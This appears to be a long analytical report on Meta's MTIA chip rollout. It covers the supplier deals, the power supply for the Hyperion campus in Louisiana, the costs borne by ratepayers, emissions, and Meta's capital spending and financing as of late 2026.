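Meta says it buys from several suppliers because there is "no single chip that can meet all the demands" of its work. In its advertising system, for example, a large model called GEM trains on thousands of GPUs to learn which ads people respond to. Meta then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which handle live requests. Andromeda, the software that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates, runs on chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as on MTIA.

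The table lists Meta's main chip agreements as they stood in late 2026.

| Supplier | Products | Volume | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Several generations of MTIA | More than 1 GW in the first phase | Generative inference, ranking and recommendation |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs, including a custom version | Up to 6 GW | Training, inference, ranking and recommendation |
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs, network equipment | Millions of chips, with no figure in gigawatts | Training and inference, including Meta's Muse models |
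| Arm | Several generations of CPUs | Not disclosed | General computing in servers |

*AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026) describes the February agreement with AMD as covering up to six gigawatts, whereas Meta promised more than one gigawatt of MTIA. Because the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum, the real difference could be much smaller than six to one. By late October, Meta had installed its first AMD Helios racks, each with 72 GPUs, and was testing them.

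Nvidia's deal with Meta also grew in October. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta will use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, accompanying Vera CPUs and Ethernet equipment. Nvidia will also help Meta run its Muse language models and Muse AI agent more cheaply. Any success there will make it harder for MTIA to be cheaper than GPUs, because better software lowers the cost of each answer on a GPU.

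AMD is competing even more directly with MTIA. Shilov (2026), in *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4*, described a July report that Meta would use a special AMD GPU for recommendation systems. It would have 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the standard version's and less than the MTIA 300's 216 gigabytes. In October, AMD confirmed that Meta would deploy a GPU adapted to its workloads, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*. If AMD can remove expensive parts that Meta doesn't need and spread most of the design cost over other customers, it can offer one of the main advantages of a custom chip without most of the risk. AMD would still charge its own margin, so which chip is the better buy depends on the price.

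### The share of one gigawatt, and bargaining power

The News International reported in September that Meta aims to have 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027. One gigawatt of MTIA would be about 7% of that, and around 18% of the capacity Bank of America expects Meta to add in 2027. Either way, Meta will run most of its AI work on other companies' chips for at least the next year or two.

Even a small share of its own chips could lower the price Meta pays for the chips it buys. Meta can credibly threaten to move some work from Nvidia's GPUs to MTIA or AMD chips, because its software can already run the same recommendation model on different chips and shift live traffic between them. In the bank's model, Meta would spend about $100 billion on other companies' chips in 2027. A 5% discount on those chips would save $5 billion, more than half of the direct saving from MTIA.

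No public evidence shows that Meta has obtained such a discount, since the prices are confidential. AMD's custom GPU and the chipmakers' planned $5 billion investment in Meta shares suggest that suppliers are keen to keep its business. But they would want to keep any customer that spends as much as Meta, whether or not it had its own chips. *Meta's Chip Resilience*, an article in the newsletter MBI Deep Dives, calls Meta the "swing voter" of the chip market because it can spread its orders among so many suppliers. The article lists a multi-year Nvidia deal, the AMD agreement and reported interest in Google's TPUs alongside MTIA.

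MTIA gives Meta the least bargaining power where GPUs are hardest to replace. Since Meta cancelled Olympus, it has had no chip of its own designed for training its largest language models, so competition between Nvidia and AMD matters more for that work. The chip shortage also weakens any threat to buy elsewhere, because a supplier that can sell everything it makes doesn't need to cut prices.

Coburn and colleagues gave another reason for building MTIA, the unpredictable supply of GPUs. The newer MTIA chips help if Nvidia runs short of finished GPUs, but they will also be late if TSMC runs short of factory capacity or memory makers run short of HBM. The MTIA 200 was less exposed to these shortages because it did not need HBM.

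### Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon are the usual examples of companies that have succeeded with their own AI chips. Both use the chips for their own services and rent them to cloud customers. One customer, Anthropic, has ordered 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPUs, more than three times the size of Meta's first phase.

Renting out chips spreads the design cost over more of them. If four generations cost $8 billion to develop, that comes to $8 billion per gigawatt for a company that installs one gigawatt, and $1.6 billion per gigawatt for a company that installs five. Outside customers can also use capacity that the owner doesn't need, and their engineers find bugs and adapt popular models to the chip. Meta keeps MTIA for internal use, so it must find all the work for the chips itself and pay for nearly all of the software.

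In return, Meta has fewer people to satisfy. Google and Amazon have to support the models their customers choose and keep older chips working for them. Meta can change a model to suit its chip, as it did with the MTIA 200, or leave models that don't suit the chip on GPUs. This makes a small chip program more practical, but Meta still needs just as many chips to recover its design costs.

Google's chips could compete with MTIA inside Meta's data centers. If Meta acts on its reported interest in TPUs, it will have another alternative to Nvidia without designing a chip. Broadcom, as Google's partner on the TPU, would earn money from those sales too.

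## Where will the chips run, and what will power them?

Meta has not named a site for its first gigawatt of MTIA chips. It will probably spread them over many existing data centers, because the racks suit older buildings and because Hyperion, its largest new campus, in Louisiana, will not have its own power plants before 2028. Electricity for Meta's later expansion is less certain. Louisiana's utility regulator has approved three gas plants for Hyperion and plans to vote on seven more on 16 December 2026.

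### The 14-gigawatt target

Paul and colleagues, citing the July memo, reported that Meta planned to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and double that number in 2027. Meta declined to comment and does not appear to have confirmed either figure since.

It is unclear whether the memo's figures are totals or yearly additions. The reporters describe the 14 gigawatts as "overall computing power", which suggests everything Meta will have in 2027. But the word "deploy" suggests equipment installed within a year. In that case, Meta would add 7 gigawatts in 2026 and another 14 in 2027, for a total of at least 21.

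The memo's figure of seven gigawatts for 2026 is more likely to be the capacity added that year than Meta's total. Meta added one gigawatt in the first half of the year and expected to add 5.5 in the second, for a total of 6.5 added. If seven were Meta's total capacity, the company would have started the year with about half a gigawatt, yet its electricity use in 2025 averaged about 2.9 gigawatts. Seven could be the total only if the memo left out most of Meta's older equipment.

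For 2027, 14 gigawatts is easier to believe as a total than as the amount added that year. Bank of America expects Meta to add 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity in 2027, less than half that amount. The two figures in the memo may therefore not measure the same thing.

If the total for 2027 is 21 gigawatts, one gigawatt of MTIA would be less than 5% of it, instead of 7%.

### Large campuses and rented capacity

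Meta has announced at least four campuses of a gigawatt or more. The dates in the table are its own plans.

| Campus | Planned capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | 1 GW | First operation in 2026 |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | First operation in late 2027 or early 2028 |
| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | First operation in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 5 GW | Full size by 2032 |

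Hyperion began as a 2-gigawatt project. In July 2026 Meta raised its planned size to 5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*. Straight Arrow's *Meta fights order to disclose job, power figures* cites Meta's website for the 2032 date.

The 5 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* describes them as "IT capacity". At Meta's average power usage effectiveness of 1.08, the whole site would need 5.4 gigawatts. Running at that level all year, it would use about 47 TWh, nearly twice what all of Meta used in 2025.

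The four campuses add up to 8 gigawatts, but most of that will arrive after 2027. To reach 14 gigawatts by then, Meta would have to rely heavily on its smaller sites, leased buildings and rented cloud capacity.

Meta can install whatever racks it likes in a building it leases, including racks of MTIA chips. When it rents cloud capacity, the provider usually supplies the chips too, and CoreWeave and Nebius mostly run Nvidia GPUs. Rented cloud capacity may count toward the 14 gigawatts, but it is unlikely to contain MTIA chips. It could still help the program if Meta moves GPU work to the cloud and frees power in its own data centers for MTIA chips.

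### Where the first gigawatt could go

Meta didn't name a location for MTIA in its March roadmap, but it wrote that the MTIA 400's cooling system "enables rapid deployment in legacy data centers". This suggests that Meta plans to put at least some of the chips in existing buildings.

The schedule also favors existing sites, because Meta aims to have more than a gigawatt of its own chips by about September 2027, before Hyperion's first gas plants are due. In addition, the MTIA 450 and 500 are mainly for inference, while Louisiana Economic Development describes Hyperion as the home of Meta's largest AI training cluster. Meta can divide inference among many sites, as it did with the MTIA 200, because each request needs at most a small group of chips.

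Prometheus is another possibility, since Meta planned to open it in 2026. But Meta has described it mainly as a cluster for training, and GPUs will probably use much of its power.

Meta would still need new electricity if it installed the chips in existing halls, because its older data centers already use most of their power for other machines. To fit a gigawatt of MTIA chips there, Meta would have to remove a gigawatt of older equipment, expand the sites' grid connections, or do some of both. Any removed equipment that is still useful would need power somewhere else.

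### Fitting the racks into a building

One rack holds 72 MTIA 400 chips, with networking equipment and cooling racks beside it. Each chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat, giving off up to 1,200 watts from a module small enough to hold in two hands. Air carries heat poorly, so fans alone would struggle to cool so many chips packed this closely.

Meta uses air-assisted liquid cooling in older halls. A pump sends liquid through metal plates on the chips. The warm liquid flows to a neighboring rack of radiators, where fans cool it before it returns to the chips. This releases the heat into the hall's air, and the building's existing cooling system removes it. A newer building can have its own liquid loop, which carries the heat outside without first warming the hall. The MTIA 400 supports both methods.

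The method for older halls saves Meta from installing pipes throughout a building, but the radiators take up floor space, their fans use electricity, and the hall's air system can remove only so much heat. A group of 72 MTIA 400 chips needs 120 to 160 kilowatts, based on the earlier estimates for the rest of the equipment. If a hall's original racks used 15 kilowatts each, one group would need the power and cooling of 8 to 11 of them. The hall would then reach its power limit with much of its floor empty.

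The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a rack design, but a hall with enough power for 100 groups of MTIA 400 chips could run only about 70 groups of MTIA 500 chips, because each newer chip uses more power. Meta would have to plan for the MTIA 500's power use from the start or leave some positions empty later.

Even so, keeping one design for several generations should save time. According to the July memo, adopting the latest GPUs at Meta's scale "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time". Each new GPU system can require different power equipment, cooling and network cables, and technicians have to learn to install and repair it.

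### From a power contract to electricity

Meta can install a rack in days, but getting new power to a site takes years. For a large campus, Meta first tells the local utility how much electricity it wants and when. The utility then models the grid when demand is highest, including cases where a power plant or line fails. If the existing grid can't meet the new demand, the utility designs new lines, substations and power plants, and asks the state regulator for permission to build them and recover the cost from customers.

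Entergy, the utility that serves most of Louisiana, plans to build about 240 miles of new 500-kilovolt transmission lines for Hyperion's expansion. High-voltage lines carry the same power with less current, so they lose less power as heat. Entergy also plans to install batteries at three locations and increase the output of existing nuclear plants.

Meta and Entergy announced the agreement for this expansion in March 2026. The contract is due to take effect in 2028, and Entergy expects construction to last until 2031. If Meta keeps to its planned pace of one new MTIA chip every six months, it would release about ten between the announcement and the end of construction.

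Meta can shorten the wait by building power plants next to a data center. For Prometheus, the pipeline company Williams agreed to build about 400 megawatts of gas generation near the site. Such plants can supply the data center before new long-distance lines are built, but they still need turbines, permits and a gas pipeline.

Meta's nuclear contracts will add little new power for the first gigawatt of chips. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo that it said could support up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. About 2.1 gigawatts of that comes from two Vistra plants in Ohio that already supplied the grid, so the contract helps keep them open but adds no electricity unless Vistra raises their output. Oklo hopes to start its first reactors for Meta around 2030 and TerraPower in 2032, but neither company had a commercial power reactor in operation when it signed.

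A separate contract with Constellation covers the 1.1-gigawatt Clinton plant in Illinois from June 2027. The timing fits the MTIA rollout better, but Clinton is also an existing plant, and its electricity goes into the regional grid rather than directly to Meta's chips.

### Hyperion's ten gas plants

Hyperion is the best-documented example of how Meta powers a large campus. Louisiana's elected Public Service Commission voted four to one on 20 August 2025 to approve the first three gas plants, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy did not seek competing bids for that power. Larry Hand, its vice president of regulatory and public affairs, told the commission, "To get Meta and meet their timelines, we needed to move fast."

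Entergy representatives expected construction to take three to four years, which would put completion between August 2028 and August 2029. The company has since broken ground.

The seven additional plants would have more than twice the capacity of the first three. The costs in the table's second column come from *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (2026), an analysis by Paul Arbaje of the Union of Concerned Scientists. His organization opposes Entergy's application and is a party to the case.

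| | Approved in August 2025 | Pending in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3 | 7 |
| Total capacity | 2,262 MW | 5,278 MW |
| Cost of the gas plants | $3.2 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $1,410 | About $2,450 |
| Length of Meta's contract | 15 years | 20 years |

If the two cost figures cover the same kinds of expense, the new plants will cost about 73% more per kilowatt. Estimates have also changed quickly. In March, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) put the cost of all ten plants at nearly $11 billion, less than the later figure for seven.

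Each plant is rated at 754 megawatts, so ten could produce 7.5 gigawatts. Blum calculated that this would increase Louisiana's entire generating capacity by more than 30%. Hyperion would need about 5.4 gigawatts at full size, which leaves about 2.1 gigawatts to spare. Some reserve is necessary because plants break down and need maintenance. Eight plants could still supply the whole site, but seven would fall slightly short.

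Whether Louisiana needs all ten depends on how much backup the rest of the grid can provide and how fast Hyperion grows. Entergy relied on Meta's own forecast of its demand and, according to Arbaje, tested no alternatives. Greg Upton, who directs the Energy Institute at Louisiana State University, told Straight Arrow that building too little is also risky, because a shortage would raise prices for everyone.

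Arbaje also criticizes Entergy for dismissing a cheaper option, in which the data center would cut its demand during a few peak hours each year. Entergy rejected it because Meta was not interested. Training runs can save their progress and continue later, so they are easier to pause than chatbots, whose users are waiting for answers. Pausing for 50 hours would reduce a year's computing by only 0.6%. Hyperion is mainly a training site, so the option deserved a proper study, especially if it could have made one or more plants unnecessary.

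### Who pays if the forecasts are wrong

Entergy says that Meta will pay its full cost of service and that the second agreement will save other customers about $2 billion over 20 years. Entergy had already promised savings of $650 million from the first agreement. The savings come from Meta's contributions to shared costs, such as storm repairs, that other customers would otherwise cover.

Entergy's calculation leaves little room for error. Arbaje reports that the company expects $30.4 billion in revenue from the expansion over 20 years and $28.5 billion in costs, if Meta renews its contract. The $1.9 billion difference, spread evenly over Entergy Louisiana's 1.1 million customers, would be about $7 a month each. If Meta does not renew, the difference falls to $991 million, and a 3.5% rise in costs would eliminate it.

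First-phase costs have already risen by more than that. Arbaje reports that the projected capital cost rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026. Hawkins (2026), in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*, reported in November that one of the plants was over its original budget. These overruns are weaker evidence against the second agreement than they seem, because Meta's minimum payments under it cover the plants' annual capital cost. If those payments are based on the final construction cost, Meta will pay for most of any overrun during the contract.

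Customers face a larger risk when the contract ends. Entergy expects to have recovered only about 75% of the cost of the seven gas plants and the batteries after 20 years. Arbaje estimates the remaining quarter at $3.4 billion, or about $3,100 per customer. Three of the plants will take 32 years to pay off.

That sum would not be a complete loss, because customers could still use the plants. David Dismukes, an energy consultant and former head of the Louisiana State University institute, told Straight Arrow that the region is short of generating capacity, so some new plants would make sense even without Meta. But seven large plants could be far more than other customers need, and by then some may be expensive to run compared with newer ones.

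Meta could also leave early. S&P Global reported that Meta would owe a termination fee under the first agreement, but that the fee does not cover the project's full cost. The contract is with a Meta subsidiary, Laidley LLC. Entergy says a guarantee from the parent company protects customers, but critics doubt that regulators could fully enforce it. Arbaje says that if Meta left under the second agreement, Entergy could keep the plants and charge other customers for the remaining cost. Entergy would have a reason to do so because regulators allow its shareholders a return of about 9.7% on such investments.

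Fuel costs are harder to assign to one customer. Entergy recovers the cost of gas, pipeline reservations and major maintenance through a charge that all customers pay based on how much electricity they use. Suppose a pipeline reservation costs $100 million a year, and Meta and the other customers use equal amounts of electricity, so each side pays $50 million. If Meta then halves its use, its share falls to a third, or $33 million, and the other customers pay $67 million for a pipeline that Entergy reserved largely for Meta.

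Critics also object to the cost of transmission. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents opponents of the plants, says in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* that lines built solely for the data center's first phase will cost more than half a billion dollars and that all customers will pay for them. That is at least $450 per customer, or about $1.26 a month over 30 years before interest. Hand told regulators in 2025 that the first deal would change a typical monthly bill by "plus or minus one dollar or so". The two estimates are compatible, since factories pay more than the average and households less. But Hand's estimate does not fit well with Meta's statement that it pays the full cost of its energy infrastructure, unless Meta's other payments offset the cost of the lines.

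The evidence therefore suggests that households would benefit modestly if Meta stays, uses as much electricity as it forecast and renews its contract. Otherwise, households could pay for part of a power system that Entergy built for Meta.

### Emissions and water

Entergy's planned plants will burn gas for decades. They are combined-cycle plants, which use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. A modern one emits roughly 350 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A gigawatt of chips running on this power all year would cause about 3 million tonnes of emissions, and Hyperion at full size would cause about 17 million.

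Entergy responds that the plants could one day use hydrogen or capture their carbon. In Bloomberg Government's *Meta’s Planned Louisiana Data Center Fuels Pollution Worries*, a critic asked for a legally binding commitment instead of informal promises. The ability to use these technologies is of little use without a supply of clean hydrogen or somewhere to store the carbon, and Entergy has set no date for either.

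Meta has also agreed to support up to 4 gigawatts of solar and other renewable power in Louisiana, 1.5 under the first agreement and 2.5 under the second. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and over a year they average perhaps a quarter of their maximum output. Four gigawatts of solar would generate about 9 TWh a year, less than a fifth of what Hyperion could use. That would reduce emissions from the grid, but gas would still provide most of the campus's power.

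Residents who spoke at the 2025 hearing were also worried about local water. Meta says it pays the full cost of the water its data center uses and the related infrastructure. It has promised more than $1 billion for local infrastructure, including roads, water and wastewater systems, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026). These commitments address who pays for the infrastructure, but not how much water is available.

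The data center's own water use depends largely on its cooling. The liquid that cools the chips circulates in a closed loop and rarely needs replacing, but a building may evaporate water to get rid of the heat. A combined-cycle gas plant with cooling towers also evaporates water, typically about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If Hyperion got all its power from such plants, they would evaporate about 26 million gallons a day at full output. Three of the seven proposed plants would be in Pointe Coupee Parish, near Baton Rouge, so some of that evaporation would happen far from the data center.

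### Disclosure and local consent

The project has strong political support in Louisiana. Governor Jeff Landry has promoted it from the start, and Foster Campbell, the commissioner whose district includes the site, said at the 2025 hearing, "I'm for it 1,000%." Louisiana Economic Development expects 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones. Dismukes expects the tax revenue to benefit schools and roads.

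Opponents object most to how the state made its decisions. In December 2025 the commission adopted a fast-track procedure called the "lightning directive". Under it, utilities don't have to show through competitive bids that a new plant is the cheapest option, and an administrative law judge doesn't make the usual recommendation. The commission voted 4–1 in April 2026 to use the procedure for the seven plants, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments* (2026).

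The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy asked for evidence of how many permanent jobs Meta would create and how much electricity it would need. An administrative law judge issued a subpoena for the documents in July. Meta called the subpoena "unreasonable, oppressive" and unnecessary, but the judge upheld it. *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reported that the commissioners overruled the judge by three votes to one on 12 August.

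A company can have good reasons to hide its plans from competitors, and regulators often let parties see confidential documents without publishing them. But electricity demand is the main justification for the seven plants. Without the documents, the opponents cannot test Entergy's forecast, and Entergy itself can rely only on what Meta tells it.

The commission's independence is also in question. Hand twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, according to records obtained for *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026). Utilities often propose wording to regulators, but the practice makes it harder for residents to trust that the commission weighed their objections.

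In late September, Earthjustice appealed the disclosure decision to a state court in Baton Rouge on behalf of the two groups (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*). Louisiana groups have since asked a judge to stop the 16 December vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2 December 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

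### Political limits on construction

State politics has so far made it easier to build Hyperion, but data centers have become less popular across the country. Meta and other technology companies have responded with a White House pledge to protect other electricity customers from the cost of their projects. Meta cites the pledge in support of the Louisiana expansion, but it does not set electricity rates, which are largely up to state regulators. According to a statement published by Earthjustice, Louisiana's commission would have to enforce the pledge.

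In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator ordered large new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory, which includes New Albany, to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule makes speculative projects expensive and gives companies a reason to forecast their demand carefully.

Local governments can refuse to allow new data centers. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned them for a year. Such bans affect undeveloped sites more than campuses already under construction, so they threaten Meta's plans for the 2030s more than its first gigawatt of MTIA chips.

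Rejecting or delaying the seven gas plants would also have little effect on that first gigawatt, unless Meta has decided to put the chips at Hyperion. The three approved plants match the 2.2 gigawatts Meta originally told regulators it might need. Without more power, Hyperion could not grow far beyond that, and Meta would have to find almost 3 gigawatts elsewhere for the rest of the computing equipment it plans to install there.

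## What does the rollout cost, and can Meta pay for it?

The first gigawatt will probably cost Meta about $15 billion for chips, memory and network equipment, or about $30 billion if it also needs new buildings. These are estimates, because neither company has disclosed a price. Meta can afford either amount, since its operations brought in about $33 billion of cash in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its AI program as a whole is much harder to fund, and in October Meta announced plans to sell up to $97.5 billion of new stock.

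### The price of a gigawatt

The best-known estimate is that Broadcom will earn about $25 billion in hardware revenue per gigawatt. *Meta Platforms Extends MTIA Chip Partnership Through 2029 Multi-Gigawatt Buildouts*, an automated summary for investors, attributes the estimate to analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho but does not include their calculation or define "hardware". The summary also refers to Meta's future use of "TPU v8", a Google chip, so Mizuho's figure may describe Broadcom's TPU deal with Google and Anthropic instead.

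Two other sets of figures suggest a lower price. Tan's sales forecast averages $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Bank of America's assumptions, which Duprey reported, give $20 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt for chips from other companies and 40% less for MTIA.

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | Broadcom's hardware revenue | About $25 billion |
| Tan's forecast | Broadcom's AI chips and network equipment, averaged over all customers | About $11.7 billion |
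| Bank of America, bought chips | Chips | $20–24 billion |
| Bank of America, MTIA | Chips | $12–14 billion |
| Bank of America, whole site | Everything, with bought chips | $33–40 billion |

The lower figures are more plausible for MTIA. If a one-gigawatt site holds 420,000 to 560,000 MTIA 400 chips, Mizuho's estimate is equivalent to $45,000 to $60,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the network. At that price, which is more than Bank of America assumes for GPUs, Meta would save nothing by designing its own chip. Tan's average is equivalent to $21,000 to $28,000 per chip, but it is only a rough guide to Meta's price because Broadcom may supply more of the hardware to some customers than to others.

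If the $11.7 billion splits the way Broadcom's current sales do, about $8.5 billion would be for accelerators and at most $3.2 billion for networking. Meta has to buy the high-bandwidth memory separately. At an assumed $20 a gigabyte, the memory for a gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips would cost $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion. That brings the total to $14 billion to $15 billion, not counting ordinary processors, storage and racks.

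Buildings could cost as much again. Under Bank of America's assumptions, everything except chips costs $13 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt. Hyperion's first phase comes to a similar figure, roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital expected to spend about $27 billion on its buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, and Meta was then planning about two gigawatts there.

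Meta would spend much less on construction if it put the chips in existing halls, as it seems to intend. It would still pay for electricity. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, using a gigawatt continuously for a year would cost about $526 million. That price would include a share of the cost of the utility's power plants, so adding that cost separately would count it twice.

All these totals are for a one-gigawatt site. If Meta meant one gigawatt of accelerators alone, the cost could be up to twice as high.

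### How Meta's spending plans grew

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. That October, Li said it would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* (2025). Meta has raised its forecast three times since giving the first range in January.

| Date of forecast | Capital expenditure expected for 2026 |
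|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion |

Only the April revision raised the top of the range. Meta (2026) attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data center costs for later years. Much of the extra $10 billion therefore bought no additional computing power.

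*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Spending in the second and third quarters totaled $66 billion, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Unless Meta spent more in the first quarter than in the second, it would have to spend at least $38 billion in the fourth to reach even the bottom of its range.

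Meta does not appear to have given a figure for 2027. Li declined to provide one in July, but said Meta was trying to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027 because "near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity". In October the company was still working on its 2027 budget and planned to keep investing heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The most likely time for Meta to give a figure is with its next results, which Who Reports Today's *META earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026) expects around 27 January.

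Meta will probably pay for most of the first gigawatt's chips in 2027, because production of the MTIA 400 was due to start only in September. Part of the 2026 budget is also for buildings that will open in 2028 or later. So although the first gigawatt's $30 billion cost equals about 21% of Meta's $140 billion capital expenditure for 2026, MTIA is not taking a fifth of that year's budget.

The two figures also cover different things. Capital expenditure excludes electricity and most engineers' salaries, which are running costs, and it may exclude rent on a building, depending on the type of lease. If Meta used existing halls and paid $3 billion of a $15 billion equipment bill in 2026 and the rest in 2027, MTIA would account for about 2% of capital expenditure in 2026. It would account for 6% in 2027 if that year's total were $200 billion, the amount Bank of America expects Meta's new capacity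 to cost.

### How the cost reaches the accounts

When Meta pays for a server, its cash falls immediately, but its profit falls gradually through depreciation. Meta spreads the price evenly over the years it expects the server to last and deducts one year's share from profit each year. In 2025 it assumed that most of its servers would last 5.5 years.

Suppose that in 2027 Meta pays $15 billion for a gigawatt of equipment and $15 billion for new buildings, and starts using them on 1 July. It depreciates the equipment over 5.5 years and the buildings over an assumed 25 years.

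| Year | Cash paid | Depreciation of equipment | Depreciation of buildings | Total charged against profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $30 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Each year from 2028 to 2032 | None | $2.7 billion | $0.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 2033 | None | None | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

In 2027 the project reduces free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, by $30 billion, but profit before tax by only $1.7 billion. Profit falls less because the spending is deducted from it over several years, as depreciation. A company's profit therefore looks healthier than its cash flow while its spending is rising fast, and weaker after it cuts spending.

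Meta's 2026 spending will have a much larger effect. If the total is $140 billion and 60% of it goes to equipment, the same method gives about $17.5 billion of depreciation a year, or about a fifth of Meta's annualized third-quarter operating income, excluding a large legal charge.

### Legal costs and AI costs in the third quarter

Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its first shortfall in more than a decade, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026). Operating income also fell by 37% (Meta, 2026), but for different reasons.

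| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Operating income without the 2026 settlement | $20.5 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Cash from operations | $30.0 billion | $32.8 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | −$2.1 billion |

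Operating income fell because of a settlement with US states over the safety of young users. Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion over the next decade, depending partly on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate, and recorded a charge of about $9.9 billion. Without the charge, Gerut reported, operating income would have been $22.9 billion, up 12% from a year earlier. Profit after tax was almost 50% below what investors expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

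AI spending caused the drop in free cash flow. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, while cash from operations (free cash flow plus capital expenditure) rose by about $2.8 billion. The settlement probably had little effect on cash that quarter, because Meta will pay it over many years.

AI also reduced profit, though less visibly. Even without the settlement, the operating margin would have been about 35%, down from 40%. Who Reports Today lists a 45% increase in the cost of revenue, which includes much of the expense of running data centers, and a 32% increase in research and development. Together, the two rose by about $9.1 billion. Some of that increase was unrelated to AI, but depreciation, rented computing and AI researchers' pay are among Meta's fastest-growing costs.

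Net income is a poor guide to whether Meta can pay for the rollout. It rose from $2.7 billion to $9.9 billion, but only because a one-time tax expense of $15.93 billion, reported by Longport, had lowered the figure for the third quarter of 2025. Without that expense and the settlement, net income would have grown by about 2%, while revenue grew by 26%.

Another legal bill could reduce the cash Meta has for AI. Hours before Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company had set money aside for the penalty but had not disclosed how much. The full penalty would be close to the cost of a gigawatt of MTIA chips, including new buildings.

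### Where the money comes from

Advertising pays for most of the expansion. At the third quarter's rate, Meta's operations bring in about $131 billion of cash a year, slightly less than its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, about $8 billion less than three months earlier. Its long-term debt was $80.92 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026).

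Much of that debt is in bonds, which Meta repays with interest after a fixed number of years. Li said in July that Meta was using more debt to bring down its cost of capital, and that long-term borrowing suits long-lived projects. The argument for long-term borrowing is stronger for a building that lasts 25 years than for a chip that lasts five or six. If Meta bought chips with a 20-year bond, it would still be paying interest on the bond long after it had scrapped the chips.

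Leases and partnerships let Meta use a data center without paying for all of it upfront. At Hyperion, funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of a joint venture that owns the first buildings, and Meta kept 20% and agreed to rent the buildings. In July Meta announced another venture, with the investment company BlackRock, to develop the one-gigawatt campus in El Paso. The investors provide much of the construction money, and Meta pays them back through rent that includes their return. Meta keeps part of the risk because it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the buildings' value if it leaves Hyperion early.

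These arrangements make Meta's future obligations much larger than its debt. BNN Bloomberg reported that Meta has committed to spend about $825 billion, mostly on data centers, AI infrastructure and cloud computing. That is more than six years of cash from operations at the current rate. Rijo gives a smaller figure, $454.52 billion of AI commitments, from the same quarterly filing. The difference may be leases that have not yet started, which companies usually report separately. Even the smaller figure is almost twice the $237.67 billion of non-cancelable commitments that Meta reported in March.

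### The new shares

Meta has also decided to sell stock. In May, its managers presented forecasts to the board showing that it would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as fall 2026, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). A committee of independent directors wrote that Meta had enough capital for its current needs, but the directors wanted Meta to raise money before companies such as Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic took the money investors had available. Alphabet had already sold $84.75 billion of equity in June.

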